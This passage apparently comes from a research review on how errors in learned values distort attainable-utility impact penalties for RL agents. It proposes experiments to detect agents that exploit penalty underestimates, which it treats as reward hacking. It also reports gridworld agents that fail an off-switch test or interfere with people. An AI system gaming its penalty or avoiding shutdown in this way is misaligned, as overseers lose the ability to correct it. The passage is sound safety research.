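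**Shared errors still change SCALE.** In the crate example, which has two auxiliary functions, SCALE is 10 and the corner push has a penalty of 5. If every value is too high by 5, the penalty is still 5 but SCALE is 20, so the scaled penalty falls by half. If every value is too low by the same amount, the scaled penalty rises.

**Independent noise raises the average penalty.** When η is random with mean zero, the average of |d + η| is at least |d|. If η is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, an action that changes nothing gets an average penalty of 0.80σ per auxiliary function, or 24σ for 30 functions. The no-op's penalty is still exactly zero, because the agent compares the no-op with itself. Noise therefore tends to make the agent too reluctant to act.

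But noise also shrinks the average difference in penalty between harmless and harmful actions. The average excess is only 0.17σ when the true change is σ, and 0.02σ when it is 2σ. An action with d = 0 and another with d = σ have exact penalties that differ by σ, but their learned penalties differ by only 0.37σ on average. So the average penalty can be too high even though the extra penalty for the more harmful action is too low.

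**Whether an overestimate or an underestimate makes the penalty too small depends on the action.** The penalty is too small if the agent overvalues what comes after an action that loses options, or undervalues what comes after an action that gains power. The following invented figures are for one auxiliary function. Its value after the no-op is 6, and the agent has learned that value correctly.

| Action | Exact value after it | Learned value after it | Exact penalty | Learned penalty |
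|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loses options | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Loses options | 1 | 0.2 | 5 | 5.8 |
| Gains power | 9 | 6.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Gains power | 9 | 11 | 3 | 5 |

Errors in the no-op's value work the other way round. Undervaluing the no-op hides losses, and overvaluing it hides gains.

A method that corrects one kind of value error can therefore make the penalty worse. Taking the lower of two estimates reduces overestimation but, according to the economics survey, can make values too pessimistic. The agent would then be more likely to notice losses but also more likely to miss gains. Multi-step targets based on poor actions have the same drawback.

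Taking the maximum over noisy estimates is a particular concern for traps. Suppose an action drops the robot into a pit where all five of its actions do nothing. The actions are then exactly tied, which is the worst case in Thrun and Schwartz's formula, and the bias accumulates over updates. If each estimate gets a fresh, independent error between −u and +u at each update, the estimated value of being in the pit ends up about 166u too high at γ = 0.996. On open floor, where one move is often clearly better than the rest, the bias can be much smaller, in which case the agent would underestimate what it loses by falling in. With u = 0.01, the error in the pit's value is only 1.7, which hardly matters if the true loss is 100, but with u = 0.5 the error is 83.

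This calculation holds only if the noise never dies down, which is more plausible for a network than for a table. The episode must also continue after the agent falls into the pit. If it ends there, the agent has no later estimates to maximize over, so the bias does not arise.

### A table that starts at zero

For a simple tabular learner, it is possible to say in advance which way the value errors go. The derivation assumes that

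- the world is deterministic,
- no auxiliary reward is negative,
- every table entry starts at zero,
- the learning rate is between 0 and 1, and
- the learner and the exact solver treat the end of an episode in the same way.

Under these assumptions, no learned value ever exceeds the exact one. This is true at the start, because every entry is zero and no exact value is negative. Suppose it is true before some update. The target is the actual reward plus γ times the highest learned value in the next state. That learned value is no higher than the exact one, so the target is at most the exact Q-value. The new entry is an average of the old entry and the target, so it is also at most the exact Q-value, and the same reasoning applies to the next update. Riddle's lecture slides, *Reinforcement Learning*, give the same result for α = 1 and add that the entries never decrease during training.

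So an action that the agent has explored less than the no-op will usually have the larger shortfall. This exaggerates the loss when the action removes options, and can hide the gain when the action increases the agent's power, as in the third row of the table. An agent trained this way would tend to be too cautious about losses and not cautious enough about gains. Hidden gains would also make the penalty less effective at discouraging the agent from avoiding correction.

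But if the agent has learned the no-op's value and has never tried the action, the action's learned value is 0. The learned penalty in the third row would then be 6 instead of the exact 3, because the action would look like a total loss. The penalty is most likely to be too small for actions the agent has tried often enough to learn part of the gain but not all of it.

The no-op's entry can also be too low, because the table starts at zero and the agent updates that entry only when it does nothing in that state. If the exact values are 6 for the no-op and 1 for the corner push, and the agent has learned 4 and 1, the penalty is 3, but the actual loss is 5. Whether the penalty is too large or too small therefore depends on which of the two values the agent has learned better.

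Dividing by SCALE cancels some of these errors. If every auxiliary value is half its exact size, PENALTY and SCALE are also half their exact size, and their ratio is correct. At the beginning both are zero, so the ratio is undefined and the code has to handle that case separately.

The derivation fails if any of its main assumptions is false. In a random world, a lucky outcome can push an entry above its exact value. If rewards are negative, a starting value of zero may be too high. In a neural network, an update for one state can raise the estimate for another.

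### What the convergence proof leaves open

The convergence proof in *Conservative Agency* has three steps. Lemma 1 shows that the learned penalty converges because the auxiliary values do.

Lemma 2 covers the reward R_AUP. Suppose PENALTY and SCALE are both within e of their limits. Let C be the lowest limiting value of SCALE in any state, and let B be the highest sum of SCALE and PENALTY. The error in R_AUP is then at most

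λBe / (C(C − e)).

This goes to zero along with e, as long as C is above zero, but it can be substantial before then. With a SCALE of 10, a penalty of 5 and λ = 0.67, an error of 1 in both quantities can make the reward wrong by up to 0.11, more than ten times what the robot loses by taking the detour around the crate. The reward is most sensitive to these errors in states where the agent can achieve little after doing nothing, because SCALE is low there.

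Theorem 1 covers the Q-values that the agent uses to choose its actions. The agent learns these from R_AUP, which keeps changing until the auxiliary values converge. In the proof, R_AUP must first be within x(1 − γ)/2 of its limit to bring the Q-values within x of theirs. For x = 0.01 and γ = 0.996, R_AUP must be within 0.00002 of its limit.

This last stage can go wrong even if the auxiliary values are good enough. *Penalizing impact via attainable utility preservation* discusses an agent that was supposed to reach a goal without stopping a person from eating sushi, but interfered at one setting of the penalty. Planning agents that used the learned auxiliary values behaved well at the same setting. Turner suspected, and later confirmed, that the online learning process caused the fault. Bad behavior by a learned-penalty agent therefore does not by itself show that its penalty gap is large.

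The proof also assumes that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and that the learning rates sum to infinity while their squares have a finite sum. A rate of 1/k on the k-th visit meets the condition on learning rates, but the constant rate of α = 1 that Turner and colleagues used in their experiments does not. According to the conditions that Riddle lists, a constant rate of 1 still leads to the exact values in a deterministic world, provided the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Neither guarantee applies to neural networks.

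A training run stops after a finite number of episodes, and the theorem gives no rate of convergence, so we can't use it to calculate how many episodes are enough. Turner and colleagues found that performance in the crate world was best at a discount factor of about 0.996 and got worse closer to 1. They attribute the decline to the auxiliary values taking more experience to learn. Whenever training stops, the agent will have tried some actions far less often than others, and the theorem puts no limit on the errors in the values of those rarely tried actions.

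## How is a comparison along the agent's own path designed?

A penalized agent encounters only the errors along its path, and those errors help determine the path. The average error over the whole environment can be small even if the agent spends its time where the penalty is far too low, and it can be large because of states that no agent visits. A comparison along the path records where each agent goes and measures the gap between the learned and exact penalties there. The design below is a proposal, but most of its parts have precedents in work on value errors and faulty reward functions.

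### The protocol

1. Fix the environment, the discount factor, the rule that ends an episode, the form of the no-op comparison and the auxiliary set.
2. Compute the exact auxiliary Q-values, and from them the exact penalty for every state and action.
3. Train the estimator on the same auxiliary set with many random seeds. Save copies at intervals, and count how often each state-action pair occurs in the training data.
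4. For each seed, give the same task to a learned-penalty agent, an exact-penalty agent and an unpenalized agent.
5. Record the state-action pairs that each agent visits under its final policy.
6. Compute the penalty gap at every recorded pair, using that seed's estimator for all three agents.
7. Compare the learned-penalty agent's on-path gap with the average gap over all pairs, over the estimator's training data and over the other two agents' paths.

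Only the learned-penalty agent uses the estimator, so the other two agents cannot have reacted to the estimator's errors. Their paths show how large the gap between the learned and exact estimates is in places where the task or the true penalty would lead an agent without the estimator's influence.

The comparison could start with the gridworlds in *Conservative Agency*. The agent acts at random for 4,000 episodes, then at random only a fifth of the time for another 2,000. Turner and colleagues evaluate the final policy without random actions. Most of the training data therefore comes from random actions, while the final path is at most 20 steps long, so the average gap between learned and exact estimates may be very different in the training data and along that path. They also draw a new auxiliary set for each trial, so differences between trials can come from either the auxiliary functions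 or randomness in training. Training several seeds on each auxiliary set would separate the two.

The true values have to come from a solver. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) describes a check that takes less computation, which compares learned values with the rewards the agent later collects from the state-action pairs it encounters. This works for the value of the policy the agent follows, but an AUP agent does not pursue its auxiliary rewards, so the amount it collects is a poor guide to the amount it could have collected.

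Gridworlds often have several equally good routes, and two agents may take different ones only because of the order in which the code lists the actions. In *Q-Learning Lab*, Jueng (2026) checked tabular Q-learning against value iteration on a 5×5 grid and counted any optimal action as correct. When comparing paths, the experimenter can use the same tie-breaking rule for every agent or average over all the best routes.

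### The visitation distribution

"The pairs an agent visits" needs a definition, since an agent may visit some pairs more often or sooner than others. For a policy π, the visitation distribution is

d_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t · P(s_t = s, a_t = a)

where t counts steps from 0 and P is the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t. The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call this the occupancy measure, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the same form. The on-path gap is then

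on-path gap = Σ_{s,a} d_π(s, a) · penalty gap(s, a).

In a small environment, the experimenter can compute the distribution without sampling any paths. They start with all the probability on the starting state, move it forward one step at a time using the policy and the transition function, and add up the discounted weights.

Discounting gives early steps more weight. At γ = 0.996 the twentieth step still has 93% of the weight of the first, so plain visit counts would give almost the same answer in a 20-step episode. At γ = 0.9 the twentieth step has only 14%.

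The discounted form has the advantage of a direct link to the agent's objective. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, build their analysis on the fact that a policy's return is the sum, over all pairs, of visitation times reward. The learned-penalty and exact-penalty agents have rewards that differ only in the scaled penalty, PENALTY/SCALE. Call a route's penalized return its apparent return if the penalty is the learned one, and its true return if the penalty is exact. It follows that

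apparent return − true return = −λ/(1 − γ) · (on-path gap in the scaled penalty).

An agent with a learned penalty behaves like an agent with the exact penalty that earns an extra reward wherever the learned penalty is too low. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) similarly describes errors in learned values as additional rewards that obscure the true ones.

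The average can be misleading because the no-op's penalty gap is always zero. If an agent makes one bad move on its first step and then waits forever, that move gets 10% of the total weight at γ = 0.9 and 0.4% at γ = 0.996, and all the remaining weight falls on gaps of zero. If the episode ended after the bad move instead, an average over the recorded steps would be many times larger for the same mistake. A study should therefore also report the discounted total, which leaves out the factor 1 − γ.

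The gap over all pairs is the easiest comparison to compute but the least informative, because it depends on how many irrelevant states the environment contains. In Jueng's experiment, the errors that remained after 50,000 episodes were mostly in states far from the start that the agent rarely visited, so a uniform average would have overstated the error along the agent's usual route.

Comparing the agent's path with the training data can reveal whether the agent has gone somewhere unfamiliar. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that learn a model of their environment and train inside it. The researchers measured the model's error along each agent's own test path and divided it by the error on the stored training data. When the ratio exceeded 1.35, the agent collected more data. For the penalty gap, subtracting the training-data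 average is safer than dividing by it, because the gap can be positive or negative and its average may be close to zero.

In one of their mazes, they also counted how often the training data covered the cells along each agent's final path. The median was 650 for the agent that collected the data, and 54.5 and 37 for two agents that learned from the same data without collecting any. The same count along a penalized agent's path would help show whether an underestimate comes from a lack of experience.

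However, a change of distribution is not a fault in itself. Fu and colleagues measured how far the training data distribution moved between rounds of Q-learning, under weightings that included uniform, random, current-policy and replayed data, and found that the size of the shift had very little relation to the returns.

The closest precedent for the on-path gap is the "value error" in *DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020), which is the average absolute difference between the learned and exact Q-values, weighted by the current policy's visits. *DisCor* computes it in environments small enough to solve exactly. For AUP, the measure would have to keep the sign of the error and compare penalties instead of the Q-values for a single reward function.

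### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. There is one auxiliary reward function, γ is 0.9 and λ is 0.67. In state s, the agent can do nothing and stay there, or it can earn a task reward of 1 in either of two ways. Pushing earns the reward at once and leads to a state with an auxiliary value of 2. Going around leads to state r, and the next step earns the reward and leads to a state with an auxiliary value of 10. The auxiliary reward is 0 in s and r. Once it has the task reward, the agent does nothing more and incurs no further penalty.

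Working backwards gives the exact auxiliary values. State r is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so going around has a Q-value of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. This is the best the agent can do from s, so s is worth 8.1 and the no-op has a Q-value of 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29. Pushing has a Q-value of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

The exact penalty for pushing is 7.29 − 1.8 = 5.49, and SCALE is 7.29. The penalized return is

1 − 0.67 × 5.49/7.29 = 0.495.

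Going around incurs a penalty at both steps. In s the penalty is 0.81 with a SCALE of 7.29, and in r it is 0.9 with a SCALE of 8.1. Both ratios are 0.111, so each step costs 0.074. The return is

−0.074 + 0.9 × (1 − 0.074) = 0.759,

and the exact-penalty agent goes around.

Suppose the learner estimates the Q-value of pushing as 6.0 instead of 1.8 and gets everything else right. The learned penalty is then 1.29, and pushing appears to return 0.881, so the learned-penalty agent pushes. The gap between the learned and exact penalties at that state-action pair is 1.29 − 5.49 = −4.20. The gap is zero everywhere on the exact-penalty agent's path.

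The agent also pushes when there is no penalty, so its pushing doesn't by itself show that it sought out an underestimate. Without the penalty, pushing returns 1 and going around returns 0.9. The task itself therefore favors pushing, and the learned penalty is too small to change that.

The result changes if the learner has the correct Q-value for pushing, 1.8, and the agent has a third route, d. This route leads to a state u, from which the next step earns the task reward. The true auxiliary Q-value of d is 1.8, so d reduces the agent's ability as much as pushing does. The learner estimates it at 7.29, the same as the no-op, so the learned penalty for d is zero. The example assumes that the step from u changes neither the exact nor the learned auxiliary value, and so adds no penalty.

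| Route | Return with no penalty | Return with exact penalty | Apparent return, push misjudged | Apparent return, d misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 1.000 | 0.495 | 0.881 | 0.495 |
| Around | 0.900 | 0.759 | 0.759 | 0.759 |
| d | 0.900 | 0.395 | not available | 0.900 |

The unpenalized agent pushes, the exact-penalty agent goes around, and only the learned-penalty agent takes d. The gap there is −5.49.

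### Meeting an underestimate and seeking one

An agent meets an underestimate if its route passes through one. It seeks an underestimate if the error itself leads it to take a route that it would not take under the exact penalty or without a penalty. To seek an underestimate in this sense, the agent only has to maximize the learned figures and does not have to represent its estimate as wrong.

In a larger environment, the test compares the sizes of the gaps. It is evidence of seeking if the learned-penalty agent's on-path gap is more negative than the same estimator's gap along each of the other two agents' paths. Comparing it with the exact-penalty agent alone would wrongly suggest seeking in the first version of the example, where the learned-penalty agent's path has a large negative gap and the exact-penalty agent's path has none.

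The test can also miss cases. If d earned the task reward immediately, its unpenalized return would equal that of pushing, so the unpenalized agent might also take d. An experimenter could not tell from the routes alone whether the learned-penalty agent took d because of the low penalty.

A definition of reward hacking also separates the two versions. Laidlaw and colleagues start from a base policy and a proxy reward that correlates with the true reward on the pairs the base policy visits. Hacking occurs if optimizing the proxy produces a lower true return than the base policy gets. Here, the base policy is the unpenalized agent, the proxy is the learned penalized reward, and the true reward is the exact penalized reward. In the version with d, the proxy and true reward agree perfectly along the base policy's path. But the learned-penalty agent has a true return of 0.395, lower than the unpenalized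 agent's 0.495, so this counts as hacking. In the first version, both agents push and get 0.495, so there is no hacking.

The errors were put in by hand, so all of this shows only that seeking is possible, not that real learners make such errors. Some learners cannot make them, because both versions need the learner to overvalue an action that loses options. For example, a learner whose table starts at zero never overvalues anything in a deterministic world with no negative rewards.

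Such a table can still make the penalty too low in other ways, but they work less well as a lure:

- It can undervalue the no-op. If the learner put the no-op in s at 1.8, pushing would appear to cost nothing. But the same error removes the penalty from d as well, and the agent would push because that is faster.
- It can undervalue a gain. If doing nothing leaves the agent where it is, the no-op is worth at least γ times the best action, so a gain can cost at most λ(1 − γ)/γ. That is 0.074 in the example, and less than 0.003 at γ = 0.996. An error can hide no more than that.

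An overestimate for one particular route usually needs an approximator that generalizes between states, such as a neural network. If a network cannot distinguish u from s, it gives u the value of s, which is 8.1. Route d then gets 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29, which is the error in the example. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this mechanism with a tree of seven states, in which the approximator treats several states alike. An update to one of them changes the values of the others, including values that were already correct. An experiment on seeking should therefore include a network-based estimator, with a table for comparison.

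### Controls

The most direct control is to replace the learned penalty with the exact one at a single state-action pair and plan again. If the route changes, the error at that pair helped cause the original route. Correcting d in the example sends the agent around, and so does correcting the push in the first version. This control can therefore show that an error matters, but the experimenter still needs the unpenalized agent to tell whether the agent sought out the error or just met it along the way.

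One replacement may not be enough. Suppose both errors are present, with pushing at 6.0 and d at 7.29. The agent takes d, which appears to return 0.900. Once d is corrected, the agent pushes, which appears to return 0.881. It goes around only after a second correction. The experimenter should repeat the replacement until the agent behaves like the exact-penalty agent, and report how many corrections this took.

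*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses a similar loop to repair reward functions written by people. The method trains an agent, corrects the reward on individual transitions and trains again. The paper notes that correcting only a few transitions may be enough to restore optimal behavior. Its corrections come from human preferences between pairs of trajectories, but in a small environment the solver can supply them. The replacement should change the penalty but not the learner's Q-values, because a corrected Q-value would spread to earlier states through bootstrapping.

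Another control shuffles the errors across pairs, which keeps their sizes but breaks their connection to particular places. Shuffling the errors in the auxiliary Q-values and then recomputing the penalties is better than shuffling the gaps, which could produce negative penalties. Errors in the no-op's values affect every action in a state, so they should be shuffled only among themselves.

Repeatedly shuffling the errors among states while keeping the agent's path fixed gives the range of on-path gaps to expect when the path is unrelated to the errors. If the agent instead plans a new path after each shuffle, the result measures how well optimization finds underestimates wherever they are. If the on-path gap then stays about as negative as before, that would mean the original location of the underestimates did not matter much. If most of the gap disappears, the original result depended on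 where the learner tends to make errors, such as near the goal. Shuffling also removes the similarity between errors in neighboring states, which could weaken the effect for a different reason. Exchanging errors only between states at a similar distance from the start would preserve some of that structure.

**Varying λ** gives a clearer contrast. At λ = 0 the learned-penalty agent matches the unpenalized one. In the first version of the example, it pushes from λ = 0 until λ reaches about 5.6, when it stops doing the task. The gap at the push is −4.20 throughout. In the version with d, it pushes with no gap while λ is below 0.133, then switches to d, where the gap is −5.49. An underestimate that appears on the path only once the penalty has some weight is a sign that the agent is seeking underestimates.

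The values of λ should be close together, because the route can change abruptly. Karwowski and colleagues describe the possible visitation distributions as a many-sided solid whose corners are deterministic policies. Optimization usually ends at a corner, and a small change in the reward can move the best policy to a different corner. They also vary the strength of the optimization, either by adding a bonus for random behavior or by having the agent choose actions with probabilities that rise exponentially with their Q-values. Their score is the drop in true return from its peak as optimization gets stronger. A test of a learned penalty could also vary optimization strength while keeping λ fixed.

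### Freezing the estimator or letting it learn

Errors in a frozen estimator are permanent, but an estimator that keeps learning may correct an underestimate once the agent visits the underestimated state. The evidence on how well this works is mixed. In experiments by Chen, Shi and colleagues, agents that collected their own data had low model error along their own paths, while agents that learned from another agent's data tended to end up in unfamiliar states. When agents that had learned from another's data collected a further 10% of data themselves, they often recovered most of the lost performance.

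Kumar and colleagues found that bootstrapping can prevent a learner from correcting its value errors in the states it visits. In a small environment, they compared how often the policy visited each state with how the error there changed. For long periods of training, more frequent visits were associated with rising error. When they trained on true values instead, more frequent visits were associated with falling error until the learner converged.

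A visit can fail to help. In the example, when the agent first takes d, the learner sets d's entry to 0.9 times the learned value of u, or 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29, which is the value it already had. The entry falls only after the learner has lowered the value of every overrated action in u, because the target uses the highest action value in u. An experimenter should run both the frozen and the learning versions and plot the gap against the number of visits.

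A side effect of freezing the estimator is that a new agent training against it may choose actions that the earlier agent did not prefer, where the estimator had less to learn from. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained pairs of identical networks on the same stream of data, with only one network in each pair choosing the actions. Across 57 Atari games, the two networks ranked different actions best in more than 75% of states on average. Their values were similar for the actions that the active network preferred, but less similar for the others.

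A second estimator, trained from scratch on independent data, can separate chance errors from systematic ones. Brandfonbrener and colleagues did this for agents that repeatedly improve a policy using one fixed dataset. The original Q-function overestimated the values of the agent's actions. The new one lacked this bias, but its squared error tended to grow as the policy moved away from the data. They concluded that the agent had exploited errors peculiar to its own Q-function, in addition to the ordinary difficulty of judging unfamiliar behavior.

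Their gridworld has one good state with a reward of 1 and many bad states with noisy rewards that average −0.5. In a dataset of 100 trajectories, a few bad states look good by chance, and each further round of optimization on the same data moves the policy toward them.

For AUP, the experimenter would measure the second estimator's gap along the path of the agent that used the first. If this gap is close to zero, the path ran through states where the first estimator was wrong by chance. If it is as negative as the first estimator's gap, learners of this type reliably get that region wrong. An agent can seek either chance or systematic errors, so the experimenter still needs the comparison with the unpenalized agent.

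### Separating bad estimates from bad training

An agent may end up at an underestimate because it has learned its task badly. A perfect planner rules this out by taking the learned penalty as given and using value iteration to find the best route under it. The planning agents of Turner and colleagues are a partial precedent, since they had perfect models but took their auxiliary values from the learner.

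An experiment by Jueng shows why behavior alone is not enough to identify the fault. The agent in the 5×5 grid normally earns 10 for reaching a goal and loses 10 for falling into a pit. Jueng changed the pit's reward to +5, and the trained agent ended up in a pit with all 10 seeds. Value iteration showed that the reward function was not at fault, because the goal was still worth more than a pit (6.38 against about 4.0). The pit is closer and ends the episode, so the agent seldom discovered the goal. With a pit reward of +20, the agent again chose a pit with every seed, but this time the pit was the better choice under the reward function. The pit becomes the better choice when its reward rises above 7.774.

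The full design therefore has a planner and a trained agent for each penalty, which makes four penalized agents instead of two, plus the unpenalized agent. If the planner using the learned penalty takes a route with a large negative gap, the learned penalty is responsible. If only the agent trained with that penalty does, the fault probably lies in its training. The agent trained with the exact penalty shows how often training goes wrong even when the penalty has no errors.

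Errors in the world model and in the policy can occur together. Chen, Shi and colleagues gave agents that did not collect their own data the same world model as the agent that did. The agents' loss of performance almost disappeared in some tasks but remained large in others, so both kinds of error contributed.

### Seeds, rare failures and regret

Fifty seeds with 20 steps each produce 1,000 measurements of the gap, but only 50 independent samples. All the steps in a run use the same estimator, so an error in it can affect many of them. Treating every step as an independent sample would make the result look more certain than it is.

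*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) treats each run as a single draw from a distribution of possible agents. A study of penalty gaps can do the same by reducing each seed to one number, such as the learned-penalty agent's on-path gap minus the same estimator's gap along the unpenalized agent's path. To get a 95% confidence interval, the experimenter draws 50 of these numbers at random with replacement, averages them, repeats this perhaps 10,000 times, and discards the lowest and highest 2.5% of the averages. Seeds that share an auxiliary set should be drawn together.

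*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how to choose the number of seeds based on the acceptable chance of missing a real effect. Pairing the agents by seed helps reduce that number. By the standard formula, a paired t-test needs about 34 seeds for an 80% chance of detecting an average difference that is half the standard deviation of the differences. With separate seeds, the test needs about 64 per agent for the same chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation.

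Rare failures may require more runs. Patterson and colleagues describe a deep Q-learning agent that performs very badly in about 5% of runs on a simple navigation task. Ten runs have a 60% chance of including none of these failures, which makes the agent look better and more consistent than it is. An experimenter needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Some researchers reduce noise by averaging only the middle half of runs, but this would hide the failures. A safety study should report the worst seeds as well as the mean, because the purpose of a safety study is to find problems such as an underestimate large enough to attract the agent, even if only one estimator in twenty has it.

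The comparison should also measure harm alongside the gap, because many gaps change no decision. In the first version of the example, the agent pushes only if the learner estimates the Q-value of pushing at more than 4.66. An estimate of 4.0 would make the penalty too low by 2.2, but the agent would still go around. An underestimate on the path can also be harmless. If the learner estimated the Q-value of going around at 7.29 instead of 8.1, the gap there would be −0.81, but the agent would take the same route.

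Regret under the exact penalty is the true return of the exact-penalty agent minus that of the learned-penalty agent. In the example, it is 0.759 − 0.495 ≈ 0.263 (computed before rounding) for the misjudged push and 0.363 for d. It is zero in both harmless cases.

The gaps along the two paths also put a limit on the regret. If the learned-penalty agent takes the best route on its own figures, then any true loss must come from errors that make its route look too good or the exact-penalty agent's route look too bad. Therefore

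regret ≤ λ/(1 − γ) · (gap on the exact-penalty agent's path − gap on the learned-penalty agent's path),

with both gaps in the scaled penalty. For the example the limits are 0.386 and 0.505, somewhat above the actual regrets. The limit applies to a perfect planner. A trained agent that misses the best route on its own figures can lose more.

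## What have comparisons of learned and exact quantities found?

Two literature searches, the second in December 2026, found no published study that measures the penalty gap along the paths of penalized agents. The second search used only four queries and did not cover code repositories, so someone may have made the comparison without publishing it as a paper.

A full comparison needs an exact value, a measurement of how far the learned value is from it, and an agent that optimizes against the learned value. The closest experiments on agents' abilities have one or two of these. One study has all three, but it measures harm to other people instead of the agent's own abilities.

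### Rewards for keeping future tasks possible

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, come closest to comparing how agents behave with exact and learned values. Their agent earns an extra reward for staying able to do a later, unknown task in the same environment. Each possible future task i is to reach one particular state. Its optimal value V_i(s) is that state's reachability from s, the same average of γ^N that relative reachability uses. The extra reward is

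r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σ_i F(i) · V_i(s).

F(i) is the probability of task i, which is the same for every task, and β sets how much future tasks count. D(s) is 1 if the current task ends in s and 1 − γ otherwise. An agent that breaks a vase can no longer do any task that needs the vase intact, so it loses part of the reward.

Because this term rewards ability instead of penalizing changes in it, the dangerous error is an overestimate. The agent may accept a side effect that makes some tasks impossible if it wrongly estimates that it could still do them.

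The basic reward also encourages interference. If a person is about to eat a dish of sushi, the agent can keep every task that involves the dish possible by taking it away. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add a baseline policy of doing nothing from the start of the episode, and they count a task only to the extent that it would have been possible under this baseline. In a deterministic world, if the agent is n steps from a task's goal and would have been n′ steps away under the baseline, the task's value is the smaller of γ^n and γ^n′. When the agent estimates both values, taking the minimum also limits some errors, because overestimating the value of its current state cannot raise the task's value above its estimate for the baseline state.

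"Exact" has a narrower meaning in this paper than in the earlier sections. Every agent is a Q-learner that builds up its auxiliary reward as it explores, using a sample of ten future tasks. Unlike the others, the exact agents do not approximate the values with a neural network. Krakovna and colleagues checked the exact agents against value iteration and found that each had converged to the optimal policy for its auxiliary reward.

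The approximate agents use a universal value function approximator (UVFA), a network that takes a goal as well as the current state, so one network can cover every future task. One part of the network turns the state into five numbers, and another part does the same for the goal. The network multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1. After each step, the agent updates the network's values for ten goals drawn from a store of 100 states it has encountered.

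Five numbers per state is a tight limit for a room with 600 states, which has 360,000 pairs of starting state and goal. Before the squashing step, the network can only represent tables that are sums of five patterns, each made by multiplying one number per starting state by one number per goal. A search that included larger networks still selected this one.

The agents faced five gridworlds. Sushi is the scene with the dish, which moves toward the person on a conveyor belt. In Vase, a vase stands on the shortest path to the goal. Box is the crate puzzle. One Soko-coin puzzle has two coins and two boxes, and the other has three of each. The agent collects the coins, but the boxes are in the way, and the quickest routes push boxes into places they can't be moved out of. The table gives the average number of interferences (for Sushi) or side effects (for the rest) per episode over the last 1,000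 episodes, after the agents had stopped exploring.

| Auxiliary reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Soko-coin, 2 boxes | Soko-coin, 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Exact, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Exact, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| UVFA, no baseline | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| UVFA, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

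With a baseline, the exact agents caused no interference and no side effects in any world where they could run. The UVFA agents avoided most side effects. In Vase, they caused 12% as many as an agent with no auxiliary reward, compared with 22% in Box and 27% and 35% in the two Soko-coin puzzles.

The margins in the paper suggest how these failures were spread over the 50 seeds. They are 0.05 for Vase and 0.06 for Box. If they are standard errors, they match what would happen if each seed either always or never caused the side effect. That would mean 6 bad seeds in Vase and 11 in Box, with the others behaving perfectly. (The interference in Sushi with a baseline has a margin of only 0.01, which fits better with occasional lapses across many seeds.)

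Estimation error is not the only difference between the exact and UVFA agents. The exact agents had a discount factor of 0.99 and the UVFA agents 0.95. A two-step detour reduces the discounted value of the goal by 2% at 0.99 but by nearly 10% at 0.95, so the UVFA agents would have more reason to take shortcuts even with perfect values. In the two-box puzzle, the exact agents trained for a million episodes and the UVFA agents for 100,000. (In Sushi, Vase and Box, all the agents trained for 50,000.)

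The tuning rule may have the opposite effect. Krakovna and colleagues chose the highest β at which the exact agents still earned the full task reward, but required only 90% of it from the UVFA agents. The looser rule allows a higher β and therefore more caution. Running the exact agents with the UVFA agents' γ and β would remove both differences.

The results are counts of behaviors and do not include errors in the learned values. If a UVFA agent breaks the vase, the counts cannot show whether it overestimated the value of the state afterward, underestimated the value of the detour, or learned its task badly.

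Average accuracy is a poor guide to how an agent will behave. In Sushi without a baseline, the approximation led to better behavior. The exact agent always interfered, because its reward gave it an incentive to, while the UVFA agents interfered only 64% of the time. Similarly, the undertrained agent in the conveyor-belt world looked harmless because its values were too inaccurate to reveal the fault in its penalty. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves a related result for policy-gradient training, which adjusts a policy directly toward higher reward. Some errors in a stand-in reward slow the growth of the true reward, some hardly affect it, and some speed it up.

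### AUP agents that all use learned values

*Conservative Agency* tests AUP itself in gridworlds. Turner and colleagues drew 30 random auxiliary reward functions for each trial, trained for 6,000 episodes, and averaged their learning curves over 50 trials. A hidden score gave 1 point for completing the task and subtracted 2 for the side effect.

The five tests checked whether the agent would avoid wedging the crate in the corner, avoid bumping into a pacing person, leave its off-switch enabled, rescue the vase without putting it back on the belt, and let a moving pallet reach a person. The table shows which agents achieved the best possible outcome.

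| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP planner | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Model-free AUP | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| AUP, losses only | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| AUP, compared with starting state | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| AUP, compared with never having acted | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Relative reachability | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
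| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |

Even the AUP planners used learned auxiliary values. Turner and colleagues do not report results for an agent with exact values, so the table cannot show how much using learned values reduced performance.

It does show that the learned values were good enough for the AUP planner to pass every test. Passing is weak evidence of accuracy, because a large error can leave the outcome unchanged. In the invented crate example, the learned penalty for the corner could fall from 5 to about 1.1 before the robot changed its route.

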